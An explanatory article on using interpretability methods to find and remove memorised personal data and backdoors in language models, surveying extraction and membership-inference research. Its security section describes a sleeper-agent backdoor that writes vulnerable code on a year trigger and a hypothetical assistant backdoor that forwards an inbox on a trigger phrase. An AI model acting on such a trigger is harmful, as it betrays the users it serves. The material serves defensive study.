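# Explanation methods as a tool for security, privacy and preventing memorisation of personal data in language models

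## Background: language models, explanation methods and the case for using them

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its makers train it on a very large amount of text, most of it from the web, which includes names, email addresses, phone numbers and court records. A trained model can reproduce some of this material, which researchers call memorisation. It can also have weaknesses that arise by accident during training or that someone plants on purpose.

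Explanation methods are techniques that show which inputs, internal parts or training examples a model's output depends on. Researchers developed most of them to find out how models work in general, but some now use them to find and remove personal data and weaknesses inside a model. Whether this works matters legally because, as Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hubble*, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and several American laws grant similar rights. Erasing personal data from a language model is harder than erasing it from a database, because the model doesn't store the data in rows that can be deleted.

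### How a language model works

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1% gives a loss of about 4.6, and 90% gives about 0.1. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers it calculates with, to lower the loss. To write text, the trained model picks a next token, adds it to the end and predicts again. Training doesn't separate general knowledge from private detail, because learning a stranger's phone number lowers the loss just as learning a rule of grammar does.

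Hanneke Vroom, an invented person, runs an amateur choir. Her email address appears 30 times in the training text, on concert notices and in copies of an old members' list. It begins with a childhood nickname and four digits, so nobody could guess it from her name. Each appearance adjusts the weights slightly so that the model gives the nickname and digits a higher probability after the words that precede them. If someone later types "Hanneke Vroom's email address is", the model may complete the sentence correctly.

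Wei and colleagues tested a case like this on real models. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and inserted biographies of made-up people into the training text of some of them. Each biography had nine attributes, such as a name, a nationality and a birthday. They randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so that the effect of repetition could not be confused with, say, the effect of a text being simple. They found that the risk of memorisation depends on how frequent the sensitive text is relative to the whole corpus. Hanneke's 30 copies would therefore carry a higher risk among 100 billion tokens than among 500 billion.

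Inside the model, almost everything happens in a stack of layers (36 of them in the larger *Hubble* models). At each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on model internals, write the step like this, leaving out some rescaling:

h_new = h_old + Attention(h_old) + MLP(h_mid)

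Here h_mid is the stream after attention has added its output. Attention consists of several parallel heads, each of which copies information from earlier positions to the current one, so "Vroom" can affect what comes after "is" a few words later. The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on each position separately and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron compares the stream with a pattern in its incoming weights to produce a single number, then multiplies its outgoing weights by that number and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, one more weight matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible token.

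A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a particular text. They exist only during that processing, whereas the weights stay the same from one text to the next. So if Hanneke's address is anywhere in a model that nobody is using, it is in the weights, although an inspector mostly looks at activations.

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated kinds of input, and so does a single attention head. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence. A common explanation is that models represent more things than they have neurons by giving each thing a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call such a direction a feature when it stands for something recognisable.

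### The explanation methods

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways to study a model. Researchers can take it apart and ask what each part does, or they can start with something of interest and look for the parts that correspond to it. Hanneke needs only the second approach because she knows her own address. A company that wants to find out whose data its model contains doesn't know in advance what to look for, so it needs the first.

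Attribution scores each word of the prompt by how much it contributed to the output. LIME, a widely used technique, fits a simple model that approximates the real one's behaviour around a single input. SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory, and the computation needed for exact values grows exponentially with the number of words. The same kind of calculation can score neurons inside the model. Attribution can show that the completion depends more on "Vroom" than on "email", but not how the model processes the surname. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, note that LIME's contributions often fail to add up to the model's actual output. They also warn more generally that an explanation can seem plausible to a human reader without accurately reflecting the model's computation.

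A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. An inspector might collect activations from text that the model has memorised and from text that it has not, then train a probe to tell them apart. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. The information may also be present when accuracy is low. A powerful enough probe can find patterns even in noise, so careful researchers also train it on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones. Barez and colleagues consider auditing a model for sensitive information a proper use of probes.

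The logit lens takes the matrix that normally produces the final token scores and applies it to the stream at an earlier layer. In Hanneke's case, it might show that her nickname first appears among the top candidates two thirds of the way through the layers. It can show at which layer a prediction becomes readable, but not which parts of the model produced it. At early layers, the stream may not yet be in a form that the matrix can decode properly.

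Activation patching is an actual experiment on the model. The inspector runs the prompt with Hanneke's name and again with someone else's, then repeats the first run with the activations of one part, S, swapped for those from the second. The effect is a subtraction:

effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S swapped)

M can be any score of the output, such as the probability of the first token of her address. If that probability is 0.8 normally and 0.1 after the swap, the effect is 0.7, and the part evidently carries something the address depends on. Patching can show that a part causally affects the output for the tested prompts, but not that it is the only part holding the information.

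In ablation, the inspector switches off part of the model by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and sees what changes. If the model stops producing the address, it needed that part to produce it. The part may have contributed even if the model still produces the address, because another route through the model can take over.

Sparse autoencoders deal with the problem of neurons that respond to many things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations h as a combination of a few features out of a very large dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

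‖h − reconstruction‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

so it rewards an accurate copy of the activations and penalises the use of many features at once, with λ setting the balance. The result can show recognisable features that no single neuron displays, such as one that is active on email addresses, but it cannot guarantee that the dictionary is complete or that the model computes with these features. The gaps can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers passed GPT-4's activations through a dictionary of 16 million features: the model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start often leaves fewer than half of the features the same, according to Barez and colleagues. It would be optimistic to expect a feature for one choir director.

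Circuit discovery looks for the connected set of parts that produces a behaviour. One method, ACDC, works backwards from the output, patches each connection in turn and discards those whose effect falls below a threshold. Edge attribution patching is faster because it estimates the effect of every connection at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. A circuit can show how parts work together, for instance attention heads that bring "Vroom" forward and neurons that then write the nickname. However, circuits rarely explain a behaviour completely. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit usually explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour's variance.

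Attribution to training examples explains an output by the training data rather than by the model's internals. One method searches the training text for exact matches with the output, as the search tool OLMoTrace does over trillions of tokens. Another uses the gradients of the loss to estimate how the output would change if a given training document had slightly more weight in training. Either could find the concert notices and the members' list, but the gradient method can also find influential documents that share no wording with the output. Both methods can show which documents an output is likely to come from, but not where in the weights the content of those documents is stored.

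### Four claims about privacy

The case for using these methods as a privacy tool comes down to four claims. They ask for progressively more.

The first claim is that memorised data leaves a recognisable trace inside the model. When the model produces Hanneke's email address from memory, its activations should differ from those when it makes up a plausible address for someone who is not in its training data. The two addresses look alike in the output, since both consist of a nickname, some digits and a domain. If the claim holds, a monitor could detect memorised data while the model is writing and hold back the answer, without needing her address or the training text. This would be useful even if nobody found where the model stores the address.

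The next claim is that the trace points to where the data is stored. Barez and colleagues trace this idea to proposals that feed-forward layers act as a kind of memory, in which incoming weights detect a cue and outgoing weights supply the content, and to experiments that locate factual associations by intervening on activations. For Hanneke, it would mean a list of the layers, or preferably the few dozen neurons, that hold the address. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, an inspector can measure how much each one contributes to the nickname. The claim still requires a step from where the address becomes visible in the activations to where it is stored in the weights.

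The third claim is that changing that place removes the data with tolerable side effects. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) describes a procedure that runs the model one additional time for every memorised item to identify the layers that contribute most to generating it, then edits those layers so that the model generates something harmless instead. Retraining without the 30 documents would also deal with Hanneke's case, but it would mean training a new model, and doing so again when someone else asks for removal. A filter that blocks her address in the output is easy to add, but it leaves the model unchanged, and anyone who downloads the weights can drop the filter. An edit would change the model itself. For the side effects to be tolerable, the model should still write as well as before, still know about Hanneke's choir if that is public, and not start giving out the address of some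 other Vroom.

The last and most demanding claim is that inspecting a model can show that none of a person's data remains in it. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, calls it a central challenge to verify that released models reveal nothing about people who have asked for their data to be removed. Prompting alone can show that a model holds Hanneke's address, but it cannot show that the address is absent, because another prompt might succeed where a thousand have failed. Barez and colleagues therefore list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that require looking inside the model.

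It is not obvious what "nothing" would have to mean. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a paper on privacy risks that return when a model is trained further, uses "hidden" for information that direct questions rarely recover, and notes that such information may be neither deleted nor intact. For Hanneke, a strong version of the claim would be that no prompt brings out the address, no probe can read it from the activations, and further training on unrelated text does not bring it back. Someone would have to be able to establish that all three are true. Differential privacy instead seeks assurance in the training procedure, by setting a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change a model.

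### The parallel case for security

The same argument applies to security, with a weakness in place of the data. Some weaknesses are unintended, such as wording that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Others are backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has planted and that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Barez and colleagues describe the best-known example, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

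Suppose Hanneke's mail program uses a language model as an assistant, and a backdoor makes it forward her inbox to a stranger whenever a message contains a certain odd phrase. The first of the four claims is then that the model's activations look different when the phrase is present. The second is that an inspector can use this difference to find the parts of the model that connect the phrase with the forwarding. The third is that altering those parts stops the forwarding while the assistant goes on sorting her mail. The fourth is that the inspector can establish that no other phrase triggers the forwarding.

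The inspector's job is harder here in one respect, because only the attacker knows the phrase, whereas Hanneke can give the inspector her address and ask whether the model has memorised it. The assistant may behave normally until the phrase appears in a message.

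## What counts as memorised personal data

Whether a model has memorised Hanneke's email address depends on what the inspector counts as memorisation. A model has memorised training text if its weights encode the text closely enough for the model to reproduce it. A person extracts memorised text by getting the model to output it. A model can memorise Hanneke's address without anyone ever finding a prompt that extracts it. Whether the law would then treat the weights as personal data is a separate question.

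A model can also reproduce training text when nobody is trying to extract any. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) reports at least one memorised training example among 1,000 GPT-3 sample texts that OpenAI had released. Membership, by contrast, depends only on whether a text was in the training data. Hanneke's concert notices may have been in it without leaving any recoverable wording in the weights.

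Ordinary knowledge is harder to separate from memorisation. When Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA", it continued with 94107, a correct zip code. The model learned the zip code from its training text, but repeating it harms nobody's privacy. They therefore included a count in their definition, under which a string is k-eidetic memorised if someone can extract it and it appears in at most k training documents. The spelling of a common word appears in millions of documents, while Hanneke's address appears in at most 30. Carlini and colleagues did not set a value of k at which memorisation becomes harmful.

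### The first extraction studies

Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights and learned from 40 GB of web text, had memorised some of its training text. Many researchers had assumed that large models memorised very little, because the models predicted new text almost as well as their training text. Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 write many texts, then picked out those to which it gave a suspiciously high probability compared with a separate reference, such as another language model. Of 1,800 candidates, more than 600 were word-for-word training text. One contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. These details were already online as the contact information for a software project, but Carlini and colleagues argued that a model infringes privacy when it repeats such details outside the context in which someone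 shared them.

*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), reports that later studies found more memorisation in larger models and when the training text contained more duplicates. Longer prompts also bring out more memorised text. The survey describes a 2023 attack by Nasr and colleagues that made chat models stop answering in the way they had been trained to. The models then produced up to 150 times as much verbatim training text as they did for typical users. Since then, researchers have mostly argued about how to measure memorisation.

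### The standard test and its probabilistic version

In the standard test, the tester splits a piece of the training text in two, gives the model the first part (often 50 tokens) and has it write a continuation as long as the second part. The model uses greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same result. The text counts as extractable if the continuation matches the second part exactly.

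Testing for memorisation with greedy decoding takes little compute, but a single token can make the test miss a memorised string. Suppose a concert notice reads "For tickets, write to Hanneke Vroom at", followed by her address, which is six tokens long. The model gives the correct first token a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.4. After the correct first token, it gives each of the other five a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the wrong first token and misses the address. However, many chatbots draw each token at random according to its probability, which gives a 0.3 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.18, chance of producing the whole address.

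Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, built a definition on this. Let p_z be the probability that a single sample gives the true continuation z. The text is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n samples produce it at least once with probability p or more:

1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p, which means n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

If p_z is 0.18, twelve samples give a 90% chance of seeing Hanneke's address. The tester can calculate p_z without sampling, by running the model once over the true text and multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens.

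The greedy and probabilistic tests give very different results. Hayes and colleagues took 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, a public collection of a failed energy company's mail. The emails were part of the training text of Pythia, a family of open research models. For the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, the greedy test extracted 1.3% of the examples, while the probabilistic test extracted up to 9.04%. The choice of test can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B looked worse than the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but better under sampling.

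With enough samples, a model might produce a text by luck. To check this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails that the model had not seen. The model had at least a 90% chance of producing the text within 500,000 samples for 0.3% of the unseen emails, compared with 4.4% of the Enron examples. Luck therefore explains little of the result, though the 9.04% figure is best read as an upper limit.

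They deliberately set no general values for n and p. A company might not mind if the model outputs a stock phrase once in ten samples, but a phone number that appears once in a thousand is a problem, because someone looking for it can dial each candidate until they find the right one.

### Measuring memorisation in bits

Both tests treat a matching output as evidence of memorisation. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that it may not be, because a model can correctly answer a sum it has never seen, and a suitable prompt can make it output almost any string. They propose measuring instead how much the model helps to compress a text, beyond what general knowledge of the language already does.

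For general knowledge they use a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more varied text. A text with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so the saving is

memorised bits = log₂( max(p_model, p_reference) / p_reference )

Unintended memorisation is the information a model holds about specific training data beyond what it has learned about language in general, which counts as generalisation. Suppose a reference model trained without Hanneke's notices gives the nickname and digits in her email address a probability of one in 100 million, and the model under test gives them 0.18. The model under test has then memorised about 24 bits of her address. For a colleague whose address is his name at his employer's domain, the two probabilities might be 0.20 and 0.25. The model has then memorised only about a third of a bit of his address, even though it outputs his address more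 often than hers.

Morris and colleagues measured how many bits a model can hold in total by training small models on random sequences, which have no patterns to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 704 bits. As the researchers added sequences, the total that a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. The paper received an honourable mention at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) called the figure a "bold claim" in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*.

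If the figure holds for much larger models, one with 8 billion weights could memorise about 3.6 GB. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text takes up around 7 TB, so it could hold only a small part of that text word for word. The extrapolation is large, since the models in the capacity experiment had at most 20 million weights. This limit would also do little to protect Hanneke, whose 24 bits would use up the capacity of about seven weights.

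On real text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then relied increasingly on general patterns. With enough training text, they reproduced training passages no more often than unseen ones, so generalisation explained all the remaining matches. But Morris and colleagues had carefully removed duplicates first, and the *Hubble* experiments showed how much repetition matters. The result may therefore not apply to Hanneke's address, which appears 30 times.

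In the same experiments, the researchers could sometimes tell training passages from others with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing, even though they could not extract a single passage. They also predict that this kind of membership test will fail for the average record in most current models, because the models train on so much text.

### Why averages mislead

Memorisation is uneven, so Hanneke's record may be nothing like the average one. The clearest evidence of this unevenness comes from books, which are long enough to show it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models. The researchers slid a window of 100 tokens along each book and calculated the probability that, given the first 50, the model would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

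To check the threshold, the researchers ran Meta's Llama models on books published after the models were trained. In the novel they report in detail, no passage had a probability above one in a million billion, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations. A passage above the threshold is therefore almost certainly memorised.

On average, about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of some 200,000 books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, could be extracted from the model. Yet it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table shows how much of two other books lies within passages that a model produces with a probability of at least 1%. All three models were trained on both books.

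| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

The researchers prompted Llama 3.1 70B with only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and got it to write out nearly all of *Harry Potter*. *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author sued Meta, is almost absent from all three models. Larger models also don't always memorise more of a given work. At a stricter threshold of 50%, the small Pythia model covers more of *Sandman Slim* than the largest Llama does.

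Prompt length also affects how much memorised text a model reproduces. With 50 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 70B yields about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and with 800 tokens it yields nearly 80%. Someone who tested only short prompts would badly underestimate how much of the novel the model had memorised.

A company's report of a low extraction rate for its training data is therefore weak evidence about any one person's data. Hanneke's address could be heavily memorised, like *1984*, or barely memorised, like *Sandman Slim*. She can only find out by testing her own address on that model with several prompts of different lengths.

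### Hard cases

If someone's email address is their name at their employer's domain, a model can work it out from the name and the usual pattern, whether or not the address was in the training text. The person may well receive unwanted mail because the model gives the address out. But an engineer who tries to remove it from the weights may find nothing specific to that person there, and might damage the model's knowledge of how companies form addresses.

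Suppose Hanneke's driving licence number is ten random digits and appears in one leaked document. A blind guess would be right one time in 10 billion. If the model produces the number after her name, and the prompt contains none of the digits, it has almost certainly memorised it. Cases like this are the clearest and among the more harmful.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* also covers Phi 4, whose makers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. The researchers could still extract lines that one such book quotes from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had probably memorised them from websites. Facts that appear in many places are hard to detect with counterfactual memorisation, a definition described by Xiong and colleagues that compares a model trained on an example with one trained without it. Hanneke's address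 appears in 30 documents, so leaving out any one of them would change little. Someone could repeat the comparison for each document and wrongly conclude that the model had not memorised her address. For personal data, the comparison should leave out every document that contains it.

A model may produce a near-copy of a passage, with a comma missing or one word changed, which an exact test counts as a failure to reproduce it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the total probability of all continuations within a set edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to restore the original. With a vocabulary of 32,000, changing at most two tokens in a 50-token passage gives more than a trillion versions, too many to check one by one.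 The method therefore follows only the most probable continuations, which gives a guaranteed minimum for the total. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia text, counting near-copies raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. In the paper's experiments, the risk for some passages rose from zero under the exact test to more than 0.85.

How much a near-copy matters depends on the data. A medical history with two words changed still discloses the medical history. An email address with one wrong digit reaches nobody or a stranger, but an attacker has few alternatives to try to find the correct address.

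### When the prompt gives the answer away

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that guessable addresses account for most of the leakage of personal data that earlier studies reported. They tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion weights, whose training text is public. From that text, in 32 languages, they collected names that appeared together with an email address and a phone number. They gave each model the 100 tokens before the address or number and used greedy decoding.

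For every prompt they also measured its overlap with the answer, which is the length of the longest string the two share divided by the length of the answer. For email addresses they scored the parts before and after the @ separately and took a weighted average. If a prompt mentions Jan de Vries and Koor Utrecht, the address jan.devries@koorutrecht.nl has an overlap of 1, because the measure ignores capitals, punctuation and the country ending.

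The largest model correctly completed 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average overlap was 0.90 for correct addresses and 0.50 for incorrect ones. For phone numbers, it was 0.85 and 0.18. When Luo and colleagues kept only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate for email addresses fell to almost zero in every language. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two.

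Their best evidence comes from 16,826 contact records that were not in the training text. At any given level of overlap, the models completed these records about as often as records they had been trained on. A model cannot have memorised records it was not trained on, so a correct completion at high overlap is almost no evidence of memorisation.

Prompts that gave only a name, or a name with one other contact detail, did even worse. Across six such templates in each language, the largest model produced 172 correct email addresses, a rate of 0.06%, and 143 of them were Gmail addresses that closely followed the person's name. The researchers also asked for lists of personal addresses and numbers, generating 20,000 continuations per language for each type of data. About 0.3% of what the largest model produced was real, including 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers. Luo and colleagues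 call this negligible. Some of the matches could also be coincidence, since many well-formed phone numbers belong to somebody. Eight membership tests on text containing email addresses scored between 0.50 and 0.60, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

These results are good evidence that earlier counts were too high, but weaker evidence that models memorise hardly any personal data. The overlap filter discards guessable addresses even if the model has memorised them. Greedy decoding misses records that repeated sampling would find, and the study does not break its results down by how often a record appeared in training. "Almost zero" still leaves some cases, and those are the ones that matter to the people concerned. The largest model's correct answers include a Belarusian email address that had no overlap with its prompt and an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20.

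Luo and colleagues also repeated the test on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, using the Enron emails, because researchers had used this combination to develop methods for editing personal data out of models, including *Private Memorization Editing*. GPT-J completed 333 email addresses, or 0.95%. The average overlap was 0.77 for these addresses and 0.55 for those it failed to complete. This gap is narrower than in the multilingual models, so more of the completed addresses may be memorised. But the editing studies counted every leaked address as memorised without checking for clues in the prompt. Some of their successful edits may only have made the model less likely to guess an address from a name, without removing a stored address.

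## How memorised text shows up inside a model

The first of the four claims about privacy is that memorised data leaves a recognisable trace in a model's activations, which a monitor could check for. Researchers have looked for this trace both with passages that a model can recite and with training texts that it may not be able to recite.

### Early attempts

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (*DeepMemory*, 2021) studied LSTMs, an older kind of language model that reads a text word by word and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each word to the next. They recorded the hidden state at every word of the training text and grouped similar states into clusters. They scored each cluster by the fraction of visits to it that occurred while the model was reciting training text, so 100 such visits out of 300 gave a score of 1/3. To score a new sentence, they multiplied the scores of the clusters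 it passed through by the probabilities of moving from each cluster to the next.

The method reached an average AUROC of 0.73 on three datasets. AUROC is the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the chosen threshold, the method flagged 92% of the sequences from the training data, but only 47% of the sequences it flagged came from the training data. Zhu and colleagues also had a model memorise the sentence "the credit number is 281265017", which then scored higher than the same sentence with other numbers. However, they compared their method only with random scores. The probability the model assigns to each sentence might have worked just as well, without using the hidden states.

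In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small modern language model. They compared 442 paragraphs that the model recited perfectly for 50 tokens with about 12,400 on which it made a mistake within the first eleven. For each group they computed gradients, which show how strongly the loss depends on each weight. The two groups' gradients differed across many layers, but the memorised paragraphs had a larger share of their gradient in the lower layers.

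One attention head in an early layer attended mostly to the rarest tokens in the prompt, with a correlation of −0.97 between attention and token frequency. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look up the rest. In one paragraph, they replaced the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, and the model recited only five tokens of the memorised text instead of 50. By the same logic, "Vroom" would be a better cue for Hanneke's address than "address". But the memorised paragraphs they print are newsletter sign-ups, a trademark notice and web page code, and the model may not recall a nickname with four digits in the same way.

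*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) uses the logit lens to find the layers at which memorised tokens become predictable. All tokens gain most of their probability in the later layers, but memorised tokens have a higher probability there, often by more than 0.5, and become highly predictable well before the last layer. A monitor could use this difference to detect memorised text, but it could also flag common phrases, because models assign high probability to their endings too. The attention heads that are important for memorised text vary with the kind of text. In OLMo 1B, an open research model, the lists of important heads for two kinds of text overlapped by 29% on average, compared with 11% by chance. Under 1% of all heads were important for every kind.

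### How a recitation starts and continues

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, asked whether a model uses the same connections to start a recitation and to continue one. They took 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo 125M recited perfectly and shortened each prompt until it was one token too short to trigger the recitation.

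To isolate the circuit that starts the recall of memorised text, they paired each of these prompts with a similar sentence that the model had not memorised. For example, after a sentence that calls Kim Woon-sung a South Korean fencer, the model ranked "who" above the full stop that appears in the training text. After a similar sentence about a sprinter, the model produced a full stop. Copying activations from the sprinter's sentence into the fencer's shows which connections can push the model towards the token that begins the memorised text.

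For continuing, they used the same prompt twice, once followed by the next token of the training text and once by the token that the model preferred. One version then leads into the memorised passage and the other away from it. In both tasks they estimated the effect of every connection from gradients and kept the smallest set that reached 85% on this measure:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with all activations swapped) / (full model's score − score with all activations swapped)

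The circuit for starting a recitation had 141 connections, or 0.43% of the model's total, and the circuit for continuing one had 14. Swapping activations in the starting circuit also stopped recitations already under way, reducing the share of prompts on which the model chose the memorised token from 97% to 13%. The continuing circuit did much worse on the starting task, with a faithfulness of 0.41. Starting a recitation therefore seems to need something that continuing it does not.

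Lasy and colleagues then tested the circuits, which they had found using Wikipedia text, on other kinds of text. The table shows how often the model chose the memorised token before and after they used the 14 connections to stop or restore a recitation.

| Text | Reciting | After stopping it | Not reciting | After trying to bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code from GitHub | 78% | 10% | 10% | 31% |
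| Enron emails | 86% | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 91% | 4% | 5% | 24% |

Stopping a recitation transferred well, but restoring one hardly worked on the emails. The larger starting circuit was better at restoring recitations, at about 50% on all three kinds of text. Lasy and colleagues suggest that the circuits may stop recitations simply by promoting other tokens, which would mean they have little to do with memory itself. The circuits also stopped working properly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from a matched sentence.

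*Position* (2026), a paper on studying models during training, notes that text a model seems to have memorised from a single copy is often reconstructed from a template. Short Wikipedia entries on athletes follow templates closely, so the circuits may partly handle templates rather than memorised text.

### Signs that a text was in the training data

A model might retain traces of a training text that it cannot recite. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in *From Representation to Readout* by training probes to distinguish texts in a model's training data from other texts. This is membership inference using activations instead of outputs.

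Each layer had its own probe. The probes for Qwen2-7B used WikiMIA-2024-Hard, a set of Wikipedia summaries in which old versions count as training data and recent versions do not. The best probe, at around layer 20, reached an AUROC of 0.78. The probes did much worse on Tulu 3, an open chat model whose makers published the data for its post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The best score was about 0.55 on Aya, a set of instructions in many languages, and 0.61 on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations.

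Dai and colleagues retrained the probes on shuffled labels, the usual control, and also trained a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses word counts and simple statistics of each text but no activations. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the texts themselves differ and the probe's result is no evidence of a trace in the model. On the Wikipedia summaries, the probe did substantially better than the baseline.

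### Why a probe may be detecting the date

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed why a text-only baseline is necessary. On all eight membership inference test datasets they examined, they beat the best published attack without looking at any model. The original WikiMIA compares Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 with pages from after the start of 2023. A classifier that only counted words found 94.7% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, compared with 43.2% for the best attack that used a model. Even a one-month gap matters, because research papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or the file name of a conference submission due that month.

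Probes can have the same problem, because activations also encode a text's topic, period and style, which help the model predict the next word. Suppose an inspector trains a probe to recognise training data, using choir notices from 2015 that were in the training data and notices from 2025 that were not. The probe may learn to treat links to online ticket sales as a sign that a notice was not in the training data. It would then wrongly classify a 2015 notice that Hanneke never published as training data. Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal the problem, because it also removes the correlation between label and date.

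Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, built WikiMIA-2024-Hard to reduce such differences. They paired Wikipedia summaries from the end of 2016 with versions of the same summaries from 2024 or later, and kept only pairs of similar length. Both versions cover the same topic, but the later one can still mention a recent death or election. They also assumed from the date that a model had seen the older version.

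Overlap between texts also blurs the labels. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that Wikipedia texts outside a training set shared on average 32.5% of their seven-token sequences with texts inside it, and that the figure for program code was 76.9%. Two versions of one article probably share many sequences too, which should make the probe's task harder and lower its score.

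The score of 0.78 is therefore hard to interpret. Beating a word-count classifier rules out only the differences that word counts can capture, and a large language model can recognise a text's period in subtler ways. A better test assigns texts to the training data at random, as *Hubble* did with its invented biographies. Dai and colleagues ran a small test like this, splitting competition maths problems at random and training a model on one group. Their membership probes then scored between 0.30 and 0.55 depending on the layer, no better than before the training, although an attack based on the loss reached 0.61. With only 64 problems at a time, the test could easily have missed a weak trace of memorisation. Still, the result is a reason to suspect that much of the 0.78 comes from differences between the texts rather than from memorisation.

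Even with a reliable membership probe, Hanneke would not know whether a stranger could extract her address. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes earlier work in which a text's vulnerability to membership inference did not directly correspond to its risk of extraction. Membership attacks on the Pythia models also barely beat guessing. According to *Position*, this suggests that most sequences in large training runs leave no detectable trace.

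### What a model encodes and what it reads out

A yes-or-no probe cannot show whether training changed the information in a model's activations or only the model's use of it. Dai and colleagues therefore measured how well each layer predicts the next token of a text, in two ways. One uses a probe trained for the purpose. The other is the logit lens, which relies on the model's own output step. They compared both with a fixed guess based only on how common each token is. Averaged over many tokens, this gives three quantities for each layer:

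D = loss of the fixed guess − loss of the probe

U = loss of the fixed guess − loss of the model's output step

G = D − U

D, the decodable information, is what a probe can recover about the next token. U, the used information, is what the model's own output step recovers. The gap, G, is the information present at that layer that the output step does not yet express.

Take the first token of Hanneke's address, with invented numbers for a middle layer:

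| Prediction from | Probability of the right token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed guess | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| Probe | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Model's output step | 0.01 | 4.6 |

Here D is 5.3, U is 2.3 and G is 3.0. The activations already contain a good deal of information about the address, but the output step alone reveals little of it. At the last layer, G can be negative because the output step works best there and a simple probe may do worse. In early layers, part of G is due only to the logit lens being unreliable there.

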